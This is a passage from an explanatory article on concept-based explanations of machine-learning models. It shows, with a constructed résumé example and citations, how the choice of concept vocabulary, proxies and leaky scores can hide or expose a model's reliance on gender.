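# Choosing concept vocabularies to hide or expose reliance on protected attributes

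## What is a concept vocabulary, and what does an explanation built on one claim?

A concept-based explanation describes how a machine-learning model reaches its decisions in terms of human-readable properties of the input, such as "relevant experience" for a job application or "food quality" for a restaurant review. Researchers developed these explanations because most people can't interpret the numbers inside a neural network, and anyone who has to defend or check a decision needs something they can read. Each explanation can mention only the concepts on a given list, its concept vocabulary. If the list has no entry for gender, race or age, a model that uses them can look as though it doesn't. Nobody appears to have published a study that curates the concept list for a text model to hide its use of such attributes, so the evidence comes from related experiments, with constructed examples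 to explain the mechanism.

Here is a constructed example. A company uses a language model to score résumés. A regulator asks how the model works, and the company hands over five concepts with weights, along with the figures for one applicant:

| Concept | Weight | Applicant's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant experience | 0.9 | +1 | +0.9 |
| Technical skill | 0.7 | +1 | +0.7 |
| Continuous employment | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
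| Clear writing | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Team sport | 0.3 | +1 | +0.3 |

The contributions add up to 1.4, and the company invites anyone whose total is above 1. Most readers would conclude that gender plays no part. Whether the table supports that conclusion depends on how the company produced the table and on what "plays no part" means.

A concept is a human-readable property of a text that can be scored for each input. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) call it "a high-level feature representing some aspect of the input text" in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*. The concept vocabulary is the full list of concepts an explanation may use. The example here has five concepts, but real vocabularies often have hundreds. A concept score measures how strongly a concept is present in a text. A person, a classifier or a language model can supply the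 score. In Ludan and colleagues' system, a language model answers a fixed question about each text ("What does the review say about the build quality of the product?"), and a lookup table converts the answer to a score of +1, −1 or 0.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race, religion or age, that the law limits as a basis for decisions. A proxy is a feature or concept that is statistically associated with a protected attribute and can stand in for it. "Continuous employment" is a proxy for sex wherever women leave work to raise children more often than men do. "Team sport" may also be a proxy for sex, depending on the sport.

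### Three ways to produce the table

The company could have arrived at its five rows in three different ways. We can quickly tell these ways apart by asking what would happen to the model's decisions if someone deleted a row.

The first route is a concept bottleneck model, which computes concept scores from the input and then computes its decision from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

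$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

where $g$ turns the input $x$ into concept scores and $f$ turns the scores into a prediction. They built theirs for knee x-rays and bird photographs. The x-ray model scored ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a radiologist who disagreed with one of the scores could overwrite it and see the predicted severity change.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied the design to large text-classification datasets in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They added a layer with one unit per concept to a pretrained language model, trained each unit to follow its concept's scores, and fitted a linear layer on top with most weights pushed to zero. The explanation of a decision lists the concepts with the largest contributions, calculated by multiplying each unit's activation by its weight, much as in the résumé table.

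Deleting a row from the table can change the model's decisions. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from their classifier of Yelp reviews, 2,726 test reviews flipped from negative to positive. According to a separate model, built to judge whether one statement follows from another, 79% of those reviews strongly implied "overpriced". The vocabulary therefore constrains the model, and using the table as an explanation makes the strong claim that this sum is the decision. That claim holds only under two conditions. The raw input must have no second path to the output, known as a side channel (Koh and colleagues point out that many models using concepts have one), and each score must carry only the information its name describes. When a score carries more, the problem is called leakage.

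The second route is a concept surrogate. Here the company leaves its model alone, collects the model's outputs on a batch of résumés, scores the same résumés on the five concepts, and fits a simple formula that reproduces the outputs from the scores. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate $c$ and the original "black box" $b$ agree. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define it as

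$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{I}\big(c(x) = b(x)\big)$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they don't. Their surrogates are short lists of if-then rules over columns of census and criminal-record data. A concept surrogate for text follows the same procedure with concept scores in place of the columns.

Deleting a row from a surrogate doesn't change the model's decisions. The vocabulary only describes the model, so an explanation built on it makes a modest claim. If the company's formula has a fidelity of 0.95 on 1,000 résumés, then a weighted sum of five concepts matched the model's decision on 950 of them. This doesn't show how the model reached its decisions, or whether the 50 mismatches are scattered at random or mostly involve women.

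The third route looks for a concept as a direction inside the model. The best-known method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed on image classifiers. An analyst gathers some inputs that show the concept and some random ones, runs both sets through the model, and records the activations (the numbers that a chosen layer of the network produces). A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The vector at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept's examples, is the concept activation vector $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ at layer $l$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept, for one input $x$, is

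$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

Here $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a raw score for class $k$. In words: nudge the model's internal state a tiny step towards the concept and see how fast the class's score rises. A positive value means that the nudge raises it. The TCAV score then summarises a whole class:

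$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of inputs } x \text{ in } X_k \text{ with } S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0}{\text{number of inputs in } X_k}$$

where $X_k$ is the set of inputs labelled $k$. This is simply the share of the class for which the nudge helps. If 80 of 100 résumés labelled "invite" have a positive sensitivity to "team sport", the score is 0.8. The formula counts signs only, so a faint push counts as much as a strong one. Any set of examples, even a random one, yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training against fresh random examples, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

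TCAV works on a finished model without changing it, so deleting a row again changes only the description. It supports the claim that a class's score responds to a direction that an analyst has labelled. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used image classifier, although none of the classifier's own classes was called "female". They found this because they decided to test for it and collected the pictures.

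Researchers disagree about how much such a direction reveals about the model's actual reasons. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) discusses probing, a related technique that trains a classifier to detect a concept in a model's activations, and warns that the classifier may pick up a correlation that the model never uses. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) makes a similar criticism of TCAV and other after-the-fact methods. TCAV partly meets this criticism because it measures how the output responds to changes along the direction. But the direction reflects whatever its examples have in common, so if most of the "team sport" résumés come from men, it will point partly towards men.

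### What "the model relies on gender" can mean

People use this sentence for at least three situations.

Unless another sense is stated, reliance on a protected attribute means the change in a model's output when the attribute signalled in the text changes and everything else stays fixed. To test for reliance on gender, for example, someone takes a résumé, swaps the first name and the pronouns, changes "women's chess club" to "chess club", keeps the rest, and runs the model again. If the score moves from 0.62 to 0.67, the model responds to gender.

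In another, the output depends on proxies. A model may ignore names and pronouns completely and still mark down every gap in employment.

People also say it when outcomes differ between groups, whatever the reason. Aïvodji and colleagues measure unfairness this way, as the distance from demographic parity, the condition that both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate:

$$|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0)|$$

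where $\hat{y}=1$ is the favourable prediction and $s$ marks the group. If the company invites 30% of women and 45% of men, the figure is 0.15.

Direct reliance on a protected attribute, dependence on a proxy for it, and unequal outcomes can each occur without one of the others. A model that ignores names but penalises career gaps shows no reliance under a name swap, yet it depends on a proxy and will probably invite fewer women to interview. If a model instead slightly lowers every woman's score, it clearly relies on gender, but invitation rates may still be equal if the women who apply happen to be stronger candidates. If one word covered all three, a provider could answer an accusation about one with evidence about another.

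The counterfactual sense is the natural default because the five-row table seems to rule out reliance in that sense, and because anyone with access to the model can test for it. But somebody has to decide what "everything else" includes. A gap for maternity leave could be part of how the résumé signals sex, or part of the work history that should stay fixed. There doesn't seem to be a neutral answer, so a figure for reliance means little without a description of the edit used to measure it.

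Editing a text is also different from overwriting a concept score inside a bottleneck. Koh and colleagues stress that their interventions change the model's predicted concept, not the concept in reality. Changing "continuous employment" from −1 to +1 shows how the final layer uses that score, but not how the model would have scored a different résumé.

### Where someone chooses the vocabulary

People, or pipelines they set up, make choices at six points when building a concept list: generating candidates, filtering them, merging or splitting them, naming them, scoring them, and selecting which to display. The list can still look like a discovery, particularly when a language model wrote it.

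Systems differ a lot in how they generate concepts. Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT for concepts that go with each class, and got 248 for the Yelp reviews. Ludan and colleagues show a language model some texts that the current classifier gets wrong and ask for a concept that would separate them. For instance, if a three-star and a five-star review both praise the food and the atmosphere, "menu variety" may tell them apart. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, have a small language model tag every text in the corpus with topics. The difference matters for protected attributes, because a language model asked what makes a good résumé will tend to list what ought to matter. A method that starts from the classifier's mistakes or from the texts has at least some chance of finding what actually matters.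 Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, which is about images. They say that fixed lists, including those generated from class names alone, restrict discovery and introduce label bias.

Chance also affects which concepts end up in a vocabulary. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), another image paper, ran its generation pipeline five times on the same 100-class dataset. The average overlap between two of the resulting vocabularies was 0.48, where 1 means identical and close paraphrases count as matches. Two honest providers could therefore follow the same procedure and publish rather different lists, and a provider who dislikes its list can run the procedure again to get another.

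The same pipeline then drops any concept that is longer than 30 characters, too similar to the name of a class, or nearly a duplicate of one already kept. On average this cut the list from about 26 concepts per class to about 17. These rules are probably innocuous, but applied to résumés the length rule would drop "mentions a women's organisation" (31 characters) and keep "mentions a sports team". Ludan and colleagues instead keep a candidate concept only if it improves predictions on a sample of training texts by more than a set threshold. A concept for the applicant's sex could fail that test simply because "continuous employment" was added earlier and already carries much of the same information.

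Merging and splitting concepts determines how detailed the list is. Bhan and colleagues cluster similar topics, so "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both become "supernatural entities", which loses little information. On résumés, a similar step might combine maternity leave, military service and a year of travel into "career interruption", removing the entry that would have alerted an auditor.

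In Bhan and colleagues' system, a language model then names the merged cluster based on the 15 topics nearest its centre. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that automatically produced names can sound plausible even when the evidence behind them is weak, and they check the names of their own concepts against the text fragments that activate each one.

Two vocabularies with the same concept names can measure different things if they score texts differently. Ludan and colleagues score a text on each concept by the answer to a question, and both "uncertain" and "not applicable" become 0, so a résumé with mixed evidence on a concept gets the same score as one that doesn't address it. Sun and colleagues start from the similarity between the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of the concept's name and the text.

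The last step is display. Few people will read 248 rows, so explanations show only the top few. In a user study, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* showed participants the five concepts that contributed most to each prediction, with their weights. This is sensible for a study, but it means that a concept in the vocabulary can rank sixth and affect the decision without being shown to the reader.

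### Fairwashing, provider and auditor

Aïvodji and colleagues define fairwashing as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". In their scenario, a provider supplies a model and its explanation, and an auditor, who may be an outside body or the users themselves, checks them. The provider fears an audit, so it searches for a surrogate whose predictions closely match the real model's but show much less disparity between groups, and presents that surrogate as the explanation.

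The résumé company could also hide its model's reliance on gender by curating the vocabulary. It would leave gender out of the table of concepts, and a reader might take the missing row as evidence that the model doesn't use gender. The company could do this without a formula that treats men and women more equally than its model does.

A provider acts in bad faith when it chooses a concept vocabulary because that vocabulary hides reliance the provider knows of or suspects. A company that took its list from a standard pipeline could submit the same table as one that deleted the gender rows by hand, but only the second has acted in bad faith.

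## How can leaving out one concept make a biased model look innocent?

A regression estimates how much each of several variables contributes to an outcome. If a real cause is left out, its effect is attributed to the included variables that correlate with it, which is called omitted-variable bias. Suppose an economist relates wages to years of schooling and has no measure of ability. More able people tend to stay in school longer, so the estimated effect of schooling includes part of the effect of ability. A linear concept surrogate has the same weakness because it is a regression of a model's outputs on concept scores. The economist usually leaves out ability because it can't be measured, but a provider can choose which concepts to leave out.

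### A constructed example

The numbers here come from algebra, and nobody measured them on a real model. Suppose the résumé company's model computes each applicant's score as

$$s = E + A$$

where $E$ is relevant experience, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and $A$ is gender, coded +1 for men and −1 for women. Half the applicants are women, and experience has no connection with gender. A man therefore scores 2 points more than a woman with the same experience.

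The company's vocabulary leaves out gender. It contains experience and $k$ other concepts, each of them a proxy for gender:

$$P_i = 0.6A + 0.8N_i$$

Here $N_i$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn separately for each concept. The model uses none of the proxies, which might be "team sport", "continuous employment" and "assertive wording". Each has variance $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$ and a correlation of 0.6 with gender.

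Take a single proxy, "team sport". The best linear guess at gender from this concept is $0.6P$, so we can split gender into that guess and a remainder, and put both into the model's formula:

$$s = E + 0.6P + (A - 0.6P)$$

The remainder in brackets is uncorrelated with both $E$ and $P$, so the regression treats it as error. The regression gives experience a weight of 1 and "team sport" a weight of 0.6, even though changing the "team sport" score would have no effect on the model.

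With $k$ proxies, all of them relate to gender in the same way, so they all get the same weight $w$. Least squares picks the weights that leave an error uncorrelated with every concept in the vocabulary. This means that each proxy must have the same covariance with the surrogate's output as with the real score. Its covariance with the real score is 0.6. Its covariance with the surrogate's output is $w$ from its own term and $0.36w$ from each of the other $k-1$ proxies. Setting the two equal gives

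$$w = \frac{0.6}{1 + 0.36(k-1)}$$

For a numerical output, $R^2$ measures fidelity as the share of the score's variance that the surrogate reproduces. Experience accounts for half of the variance and the proxies recover part of the other half, so $R^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.6kw)$.

| Number of proxies ($k$) | Weight on experience | Weight on each proxy | Sum of proxy weights | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
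| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.23 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.53 | 0.96 |

If the company adds gender to the vocabulary, $E + A$ reproduces the score exactly, so the weights become 1 on experience, 1 on gender and 0 on every proxy for any $k$.

If we change the gender on one résumé from woman to man and hold everything else fixed, the model's score rises by 2. The curated explanation predicts no change, because none of its concepts changed. The model therefore relies on gender in the counterfactual sense, and the explanation captures none of this reliance in any row of the table, including the row where $R^2$ is 0.96.

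More data doesn't help. A million résumés would give "team sport" the same weight of 0.60 as a thousand would, only with a more precise estimate. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, ran a related simulation in which a hidden factor distorted both the inputs and the concept labels. The resulting bias in the estimated concepts didn't vanish as the sample grew.

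### Splitting the proxies

Going from one proxy to twenty cuts the weight on each from 0.60 to 0.08, about a thirteenth of the weight on experience. Their combined weight goes up, but readers won't see that unless they add up the rows. A display that drops weights below 0.1 would show only experience. A company could therefore make its model look innocent by leaving out gender and making the rest of the list as fine-grained as possible.

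$R^2$ rises in the table because the twenty proxies are distinct concepts, and each adds some information about gender. Splitting one concept into near-synonyms shrinks the visible weights without making the surrogate more accurate. If the company replaces "team sport" with five labels that always get the same score, such as "plays in a team" and "ball games", the five share the original weight of 0.60. An even split gives each 0.12, and $R^2$ stays at 0.68.

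An honest provider can easily end up with the same kind of list, because a list as long as Sun and colleagues' 248 concepts will probably contain many overlapping entries. Adding the weights of related entries back together undoes the effect, if someone knows which entries are related.

The omission changes the apparent reason for the gap between men and women without hiding the gap itself. With twenty proxies, the surrogate gives men an average of 1.84 points more than women, close to the real model's 2. But a reader of the table would conclude that men do better because they have unbroken careers, play team sports and write assertively, and the company could try to defend some of those as relevant to the job. A curated vocabulary can therefore make direct reliance on gender look like reliance on proxies.

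### Why high fidelity doesn't certify the vocabulary

An $R^2$ of 0.96 seems like strong evidence for an explanation. The surrogate with twenty proxies also agrees with the model's decisions on about 94% of applicants, if the company invites everyone who scores above 0 and experience and noise are normally distributed.

But consider a second company, whose model really does use the proxies:

$$s' = E + 0.077\,(P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{20})$$

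This model has no gender term, so changing the gender on a résumé while holding the concepts fixed doesn't change the score. A surrogate with the same vocabulary gives experience a weight of 1 and each proxy a weight of 0.08, the same weights as for the first company. The only difference is that $R^2$ is now 1.00.

Even that difference can disappear, because real text models respond to formatting, word choice and other quirks that no vocabulary captures. Adding unrelated noise with a variance of about 0.08 to the second model's scores lowers its $R^2$ to 0.96 as well. The two companies then submit the same table with the same fidelity, even though one model gives men 2 extra points for being men and the other gives them none. The tables can't show which model is which, so someone has to test the models again, either by running edited résumés through them or by adding gender to the vocabulary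 and refitting the surrogates.

The closest evidence from real text models comes from Gao and Chen (2024), who in *MCCE* used restaurant reviews that people had labelled for food, service, noise and ambiance. Annotators had also rewritten reviews to change one of these concepts at a time, so the study could compare each change's measured effect on a model's output with the effect an explanation predicted. Gao and Chen hid one or two of the four concepts from the explanation. When the explanation was a simple regression on the remaining concepts, its average error for the language model BERT rose from 1.10 with one concept hidden to 1.29 with two. For Llama 3, it rose only from 0.90 to 0.95. The comparison starts at one hidden concept, so it doesn't show how hiding the first concept affects the error, and none of the concepts was a protected attribute.

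Gao and Chen's remedy is to add "pseudo-concepts", extra columns computed from a language model's internal state and constructed to be uncorrelated with the listed concepts. With two concepts hidden, they cut the error for BERT from 1.29 to 1.02. But they probably don't correct the weights, because in least squares, adding a column that is uncorrelated with the existing ones doesn't change their weights. In the résumé example, a pseudo-concept could capture the remainder $A - 0.6P$, which would push $R^2$ to 1 while "team sport" kept its weight of 0.60. The surrogate would then reproduce the model perfectly and still attribute the effect to the wrong concept. The improvement more likely comes from matching each review's original score better, because both methods estimate an effect by subtracting the model's actual output from their own prediction.

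### Does a complete vocabulary solve the problem?

The obvious response to a missing concept is to demand a vocabulary with nothing missing. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a number. Their completeness score is

$$\eta = \frac{a_c - a_r}{a_f - a_r}$$

where $a_f$ is the model's accuracy, $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $a_c$ is the best accuracy anyone can get when the model's later layers receive only what the concept scores can reconstruct. A score of 1 means that the concepts retain everything the model needs to be as accurate as it is, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing. For a classifier of film reviews with 90% accuracy, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. If guessing gets half the reviews right, that corresponds to an accuracy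 of about 89% from four concepts alone.

Completeness does reveal some omissions. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that combines several independent yes-or-no concepts with "exclusive or", so its answer depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. If one concept is left out, completeness falls to 0, because the remaining concepts don't correlate with the missing one and so predict the answer no better than a coin toss.

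Gender on a résumé is usually the opposite case, because so much else correlates with it. In the constructed example, checking whether the twenty proxy scores sum to a positive number identifies the applicant's gender more than 99.9% of the time. The definition of completeness allows any rule for getting from concept scores to predictions, including this one. Because the proxies are enough to work out gender, the vocabulary has a completeness above 0.99 even after the company removes gender from it, if we take the model's own invitations as the correct answers.

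Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) describe the limits of such scores in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. They separate three questions: whether any rule could recover the model's outputs from the concepts, whether a particular reconstruction does recover them, and whether the contributions in an explanation add up to the output. Their guarantees cover only these questions, and they state that the meaning of the concepts must be evaluated separately.

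When an explanation is a weighted sum, three ways of calculating a concept's contribution provably give identical answers: adding the concept to an empty baseline, removing it from the full set, and multiplying its score by the output's sensitivity to it. Auditors should therefore be wary when a company offers agreement between these methods as reassurance about its five-row table, because all three amount to the same calculation.

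### How CT-CBM pursues completeness

CT-CBM is one of the most direct attempts at a complete concept vocabulary for text. Bhan, Choho and colleagues describe it in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). It tags a corpus with topics and clusters them into candidate concepts. Starting from an existing classifier, it scores each candidate by multiplying how much the concept matters to the classifier's predictions by how accurately a simple linear rule can detect it. It begins with enough concepts to cover at least 99% of the training texts and adds more in rounds.

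In each round they train two versions of a concept bottleneck model, one that decides from the concepts alone and one that also has a side channel, which they call a residual connection. Once the version without the side channel reaches 95% of the other's performance, they treat the vocabulary as complete, stop adding concepts and delete the side channel. In their preprint, Bhan and colleagues had instead added concepts until the side channel's share of the decision stopped falling.

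The resulting vocabularies are short. On news articles, with BERT as the original classifier, CT-CBM kept 12 of 41 candidate concepts and reached 90.6% accuracy, against 91.0% for the original. On medical abstracts, it kept 15 of 57 and reached 56.7%, against 62.7% for the original. A vocabulary can therefore pass the test and still be six percentage points less accurate than the original classifier.

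The 95% rule can leave a protected attribute off the concept list. If the version with the side channel gets 92% of cases right, the version without it needs only 87.4%. A classifier could use gender in a way that affects four decisions in a hundred, and the procedure could still stop before adding a concept for gender.

CT-CBM also groups concepts that tend to appear in the same texts and adds one from each group at a time, which keeps the list short and varied. On résumés, though, "mentions a women's organisation" might share a group with "volunteer work" and not be added before training stops, even if nobody meant to hide it. Bhan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consider relationships between concepts, which matter when one concept can stand in for another.

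### Misattribution with gender on the list

The regression can give gender too little weight even when the vocabulary includes it. It gives gender a weight of 1 and the proxies 0 only if gender is scored without error. If a language model does the scoring and misreads the gender of one applicant in ten, at random, the weight on gender falls to about 0.16 and each of the twenty proxies gets about 0.07. $R^2$ is 0.96, almost the same as when gender was missing. The proxies together measure gender more reliably than the gender score does, so the regression puts most of the weight on them.

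Interactions cause a different failure. Imagine a model that rewards assertive wording in men and penalises it by the same amount in women:

$$s = E + A \times W$$

where $W$ is +1 for assertive wording and −1 otherwise, and both kinds of wording are equally common among men and women. Changing an applicant's gender moves the score by 2 points, up or down. A vocabulary with experience, gender and wording is fully complete, because these three determine the score. Yet the best weighted sum gives gender a weight of 0 and wording a weight of 0, since the effects cancel out on average. The low $R^2$ of 0.5 would at least warn a careful reader that something is missing. The gender row by itself would look like proof of innocence.

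### Where the example is simpler than a real text model

The constructed example makes experience independent of gender, so all of gender's weight goes to the proxies. In a real pool, some would probably go to experience too. If experience had a correlation of 0.3 with being a man and were the only concept in the vocabulary, its weight would rise from 1 to 1.3, and the model would seem to value experience more than it does. If the correlation were −0.3, meaning women were more experienced, the weight would fall to 0.7. Real proxies also differ in strength and overlap with each other, so their weights wouldn't shrink so neatly.

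Real text models aren't weighted sums of a few concepts either. That simplification affects the size of the bias, but not whether it exists. In *Long Story Short*, Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) extend the theory of omitted-variable bias to a wide range of effects that researchers estimate with flexible machine-learning methods. They show that an analyst can limit how large the bias could be by judging the most that the omitted variables could explain. That limit might not be very reassuring for gender on a résumé, because the provider's choice of vocabulary leaves it unclear how much gender explains.

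Leaving out a concept can also make a model appear to rely on gender when it doesn't. Suppose a model rewards public service and ignores gender, and women do more public service. A surrogate with a row for gender and none for public service will put weight on gender. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, found what may be a related effect in trained models. Using 1,112 applications to a master's programme, they trained a model on numerical representations of the text to predict admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20. When they rewrote the same applications to present the applicant as a man or a woman, the model scored the male versions 0.67 points lower on average. Models with a broader set of features showed almost no such gap. Isley and colleagues suggest that the text representations had missed something relevant that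 correlates with gender, and that the model used signals of gender in its place. Their regression was the model itself, so the omission created real reliance on gender, whereas an omission in a surrogate would create only the appearance of it.

For testing, the most important simplification is that $A$ is a separate number, which anyone can change while holding the rest fixed. Gender can't be changed separately in a résumé, because the model infers it from names, pronouns, clubs and schools, and some of those also determine the proxy scores. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which measures how changes to single concepts affect language models' answers, notes a similar problem with race. After someone removes a person's race from a question, the model may still infer it from the name. Replacing one race with another reduces this problem, because the model can use the stated race and has less need to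 guess.

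## Can a concept with an innocent name carry the protected attribute?

In the constructed example, every proxy was accurately named. The "team sport" score, for instance, measured only team sport. With leakage, a score also contains information that its name doesn't describe, so a "communication style" score might differ between a man and a woman who write in exactly the same way.

Leakage makes an omission easier to hide. Suppose the résumé company's model still computes $s = E + A$, and the vocabulary contains only experience and a "communication style" score whose correlation with gender is 0.9. The surrogate gives that score a weight of 0.9 and reaches an $R^2$ of about 0.9. A single proxy without leakage reached only 0.68, and matching the leaky score would take about eight of them.

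### How gender gets into a score

A scorer can learn gender from its training labels. Suppose a language model labels 5,000 résumés for "communication style" and marks women slightly lower than men for the same writing. A scorer trained on those labels will use signs of gender, because they help predict the labels.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, work out when this happens. A post-hoc concept bottleneck keeps an existing network frozen and trains only a layer of concept scores and a final layer on top of it. Let $\tilde{c}(x)$ be the label used in training, $c^*(x)$ the true label, and $f(x)$ the frozen network's activations. For a standard linear scorer, training on the imperfect labels gives the same result as training on the true ones only if

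$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x))\, f(x)\big] = 0$$

In words, the labelling errors must be unrelated to anything in the network's activations. Random errors meet this condition. When Schmalwasser and colleagues randomly corrupted a quarter of the labels in a synthetic dataset, the scorer still got 98% of the concepts right. Errors that correlate with gender break the condition whenever the activations encode gender.

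A poor choice of training examples has a similar effect. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined a method for recognising bird species that assigns each concept to certain species in advance and looks for it only in pictures of those species. If a concept is assigned to only one species, learning the concept is almost the same as learning the species. The résumé company would make a similar mistake if it took all its examples of "good communication" from people it had hired. The score would partly measure resemblance to past hires, and so partly gender if most of them were men.

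A concept with an innocent name can also carry the protected attribute when the model gives it a soft score, such as 0.37, instead of a yes or no. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) trained a concept bottleneck to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4", and removed every 3 and 4 from the data. The right answer to both concepts was always no, so the model should have done no better than guessing, but it got about 69% right. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the test and got 67% with soft scores, but only 51% after rounding them to yes or no. Digits that are clearly not a 3 still get slightly different scores for "is a 3", and the final layer can use those differences. On résumés, two clear writers might score 0.81 and 0.84, with the difference depending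 on gender.

Rounding also discards useful uncertainty. In one artificial dataset, where uncertainty about a concept indicated the right answer, rounding cut accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%. Lockhart and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by running the scorer many times with random parts switched off, rounding each answer and averaging the results. They attribute leakage entirely to soft scores. But Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the 2021 work also found leakage with yes-or-no scores, though less of it. Rounding also can't correct a scorer that has learned to give women a "no".

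Finally, several scores can reveal gender together even if each one reveals little. Imagine that a model's internal state contains only experience $e$ and gender $g$, which are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, and that the scorer computes

$$\text{clear writing} = 0.5e + 0.2g, \qquad \text{initiative} = 0.5e - 0.1g$$

The correlations with gender are only 0.37 and −0.20, so neither score looks alarming. Subtracting one from the other leaves exactly $0.3g$. If a final layer put equal and opposite weights on the two concepts, its output would therefore depend on gender alone, but its explanation would list clear writing and initiative.

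Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a network's activations vary in only $m$ independent directions, then $m$ scores with random weights are almost certainly enough to reconstruct them exactly. A final layer can then apply the original network's decision rule, whatever the concepts are called.

### Replacing concepts with random words

Three image studies from 2026 tested how much concept names matter by making them meaningless. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) used random phrases from an English dictionary. Its standard bottleneck scores an image on each phrase by comparing their embeddings, and only the final layer is trained. This table shows the bottleneck's accuracy with random phrases and with concepts that a language model wrote for the task. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier that works directly on the image embedding.

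| Dataset | Number of concepts | Random phrases | Task-specific concepts | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet (mixed objects) | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

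Using meaningless phrases as concepts lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by 13 on bird species, so the choice of concepts matters for some tasks. It's hard to predict which ones, because TinyImageNet has 200 classes, as the bird dataset does, and the difference there was only about one point.

The number of concepts also matters. On CIFAR-10, 64 random phrases were enough for about 90% accuracy, and accuracy approached that of the classifier without concepts as the number of phrases neared 512, the length of the embedding. Wang and Paschke's own model reduces the problem by arranging the decision as a tree in which each branch uses only a few concepts. With random phrases, it reached 76.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.6% with meaningful ones. But guessing would get 10%, so the random phrases still carried a lot of information.

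De Santis and colleagues invented phrases such as "bird pizza" and had an object detector look for them in photographs of birds. When they assigned each phrase to certain species in advance, the bottleneck came close to the original network's accuracy of 76.7%, using only one or two nonsense concepts per prediction. Accuracy fell substantially when the detector looked for every phrase in every picture. They also tried nonsense names in their own method, which takes its concepts from inside the network. Real concepts did better than nonsense ones when three to five concepts accounted for nearly all of a prediction, but nonsense concepts did about as well once explanations used ten or more.

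Schmalwasser and colleagues defined each "concept" without words, as a random set of weights on the network's activations. As the number of these concepts grew, accuracy approached that of a network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with real concepts did only slightly better than random ones of the same size.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also ran a test on synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes, where they knew the true concepts. An object detector supplied the training labels. The resulting concept scores were right 85% of the time on average, and the final layer classified almost every picture correctly. They then replaced the trained final layer with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, and accuracy fell to 4%, compared with about 3% for guessing. The trained final layer had evidently learned to decode the scores as they were, so it could classify accurately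 even though the scores didn't match their names. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat this failure as distinct from leakage, because a score can measure its concept badly without leaking and can leak even when it is accurate.

A bottleneck's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its concepts match their names. A surrogate's high fidelity is weak evidence too, because the surrogate is also fitted to whatever information the scores contain. If the résumé company gave "communication style" an unrelated name and kept the scores, its table would fit the model equally well.

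### What carries over from images to text

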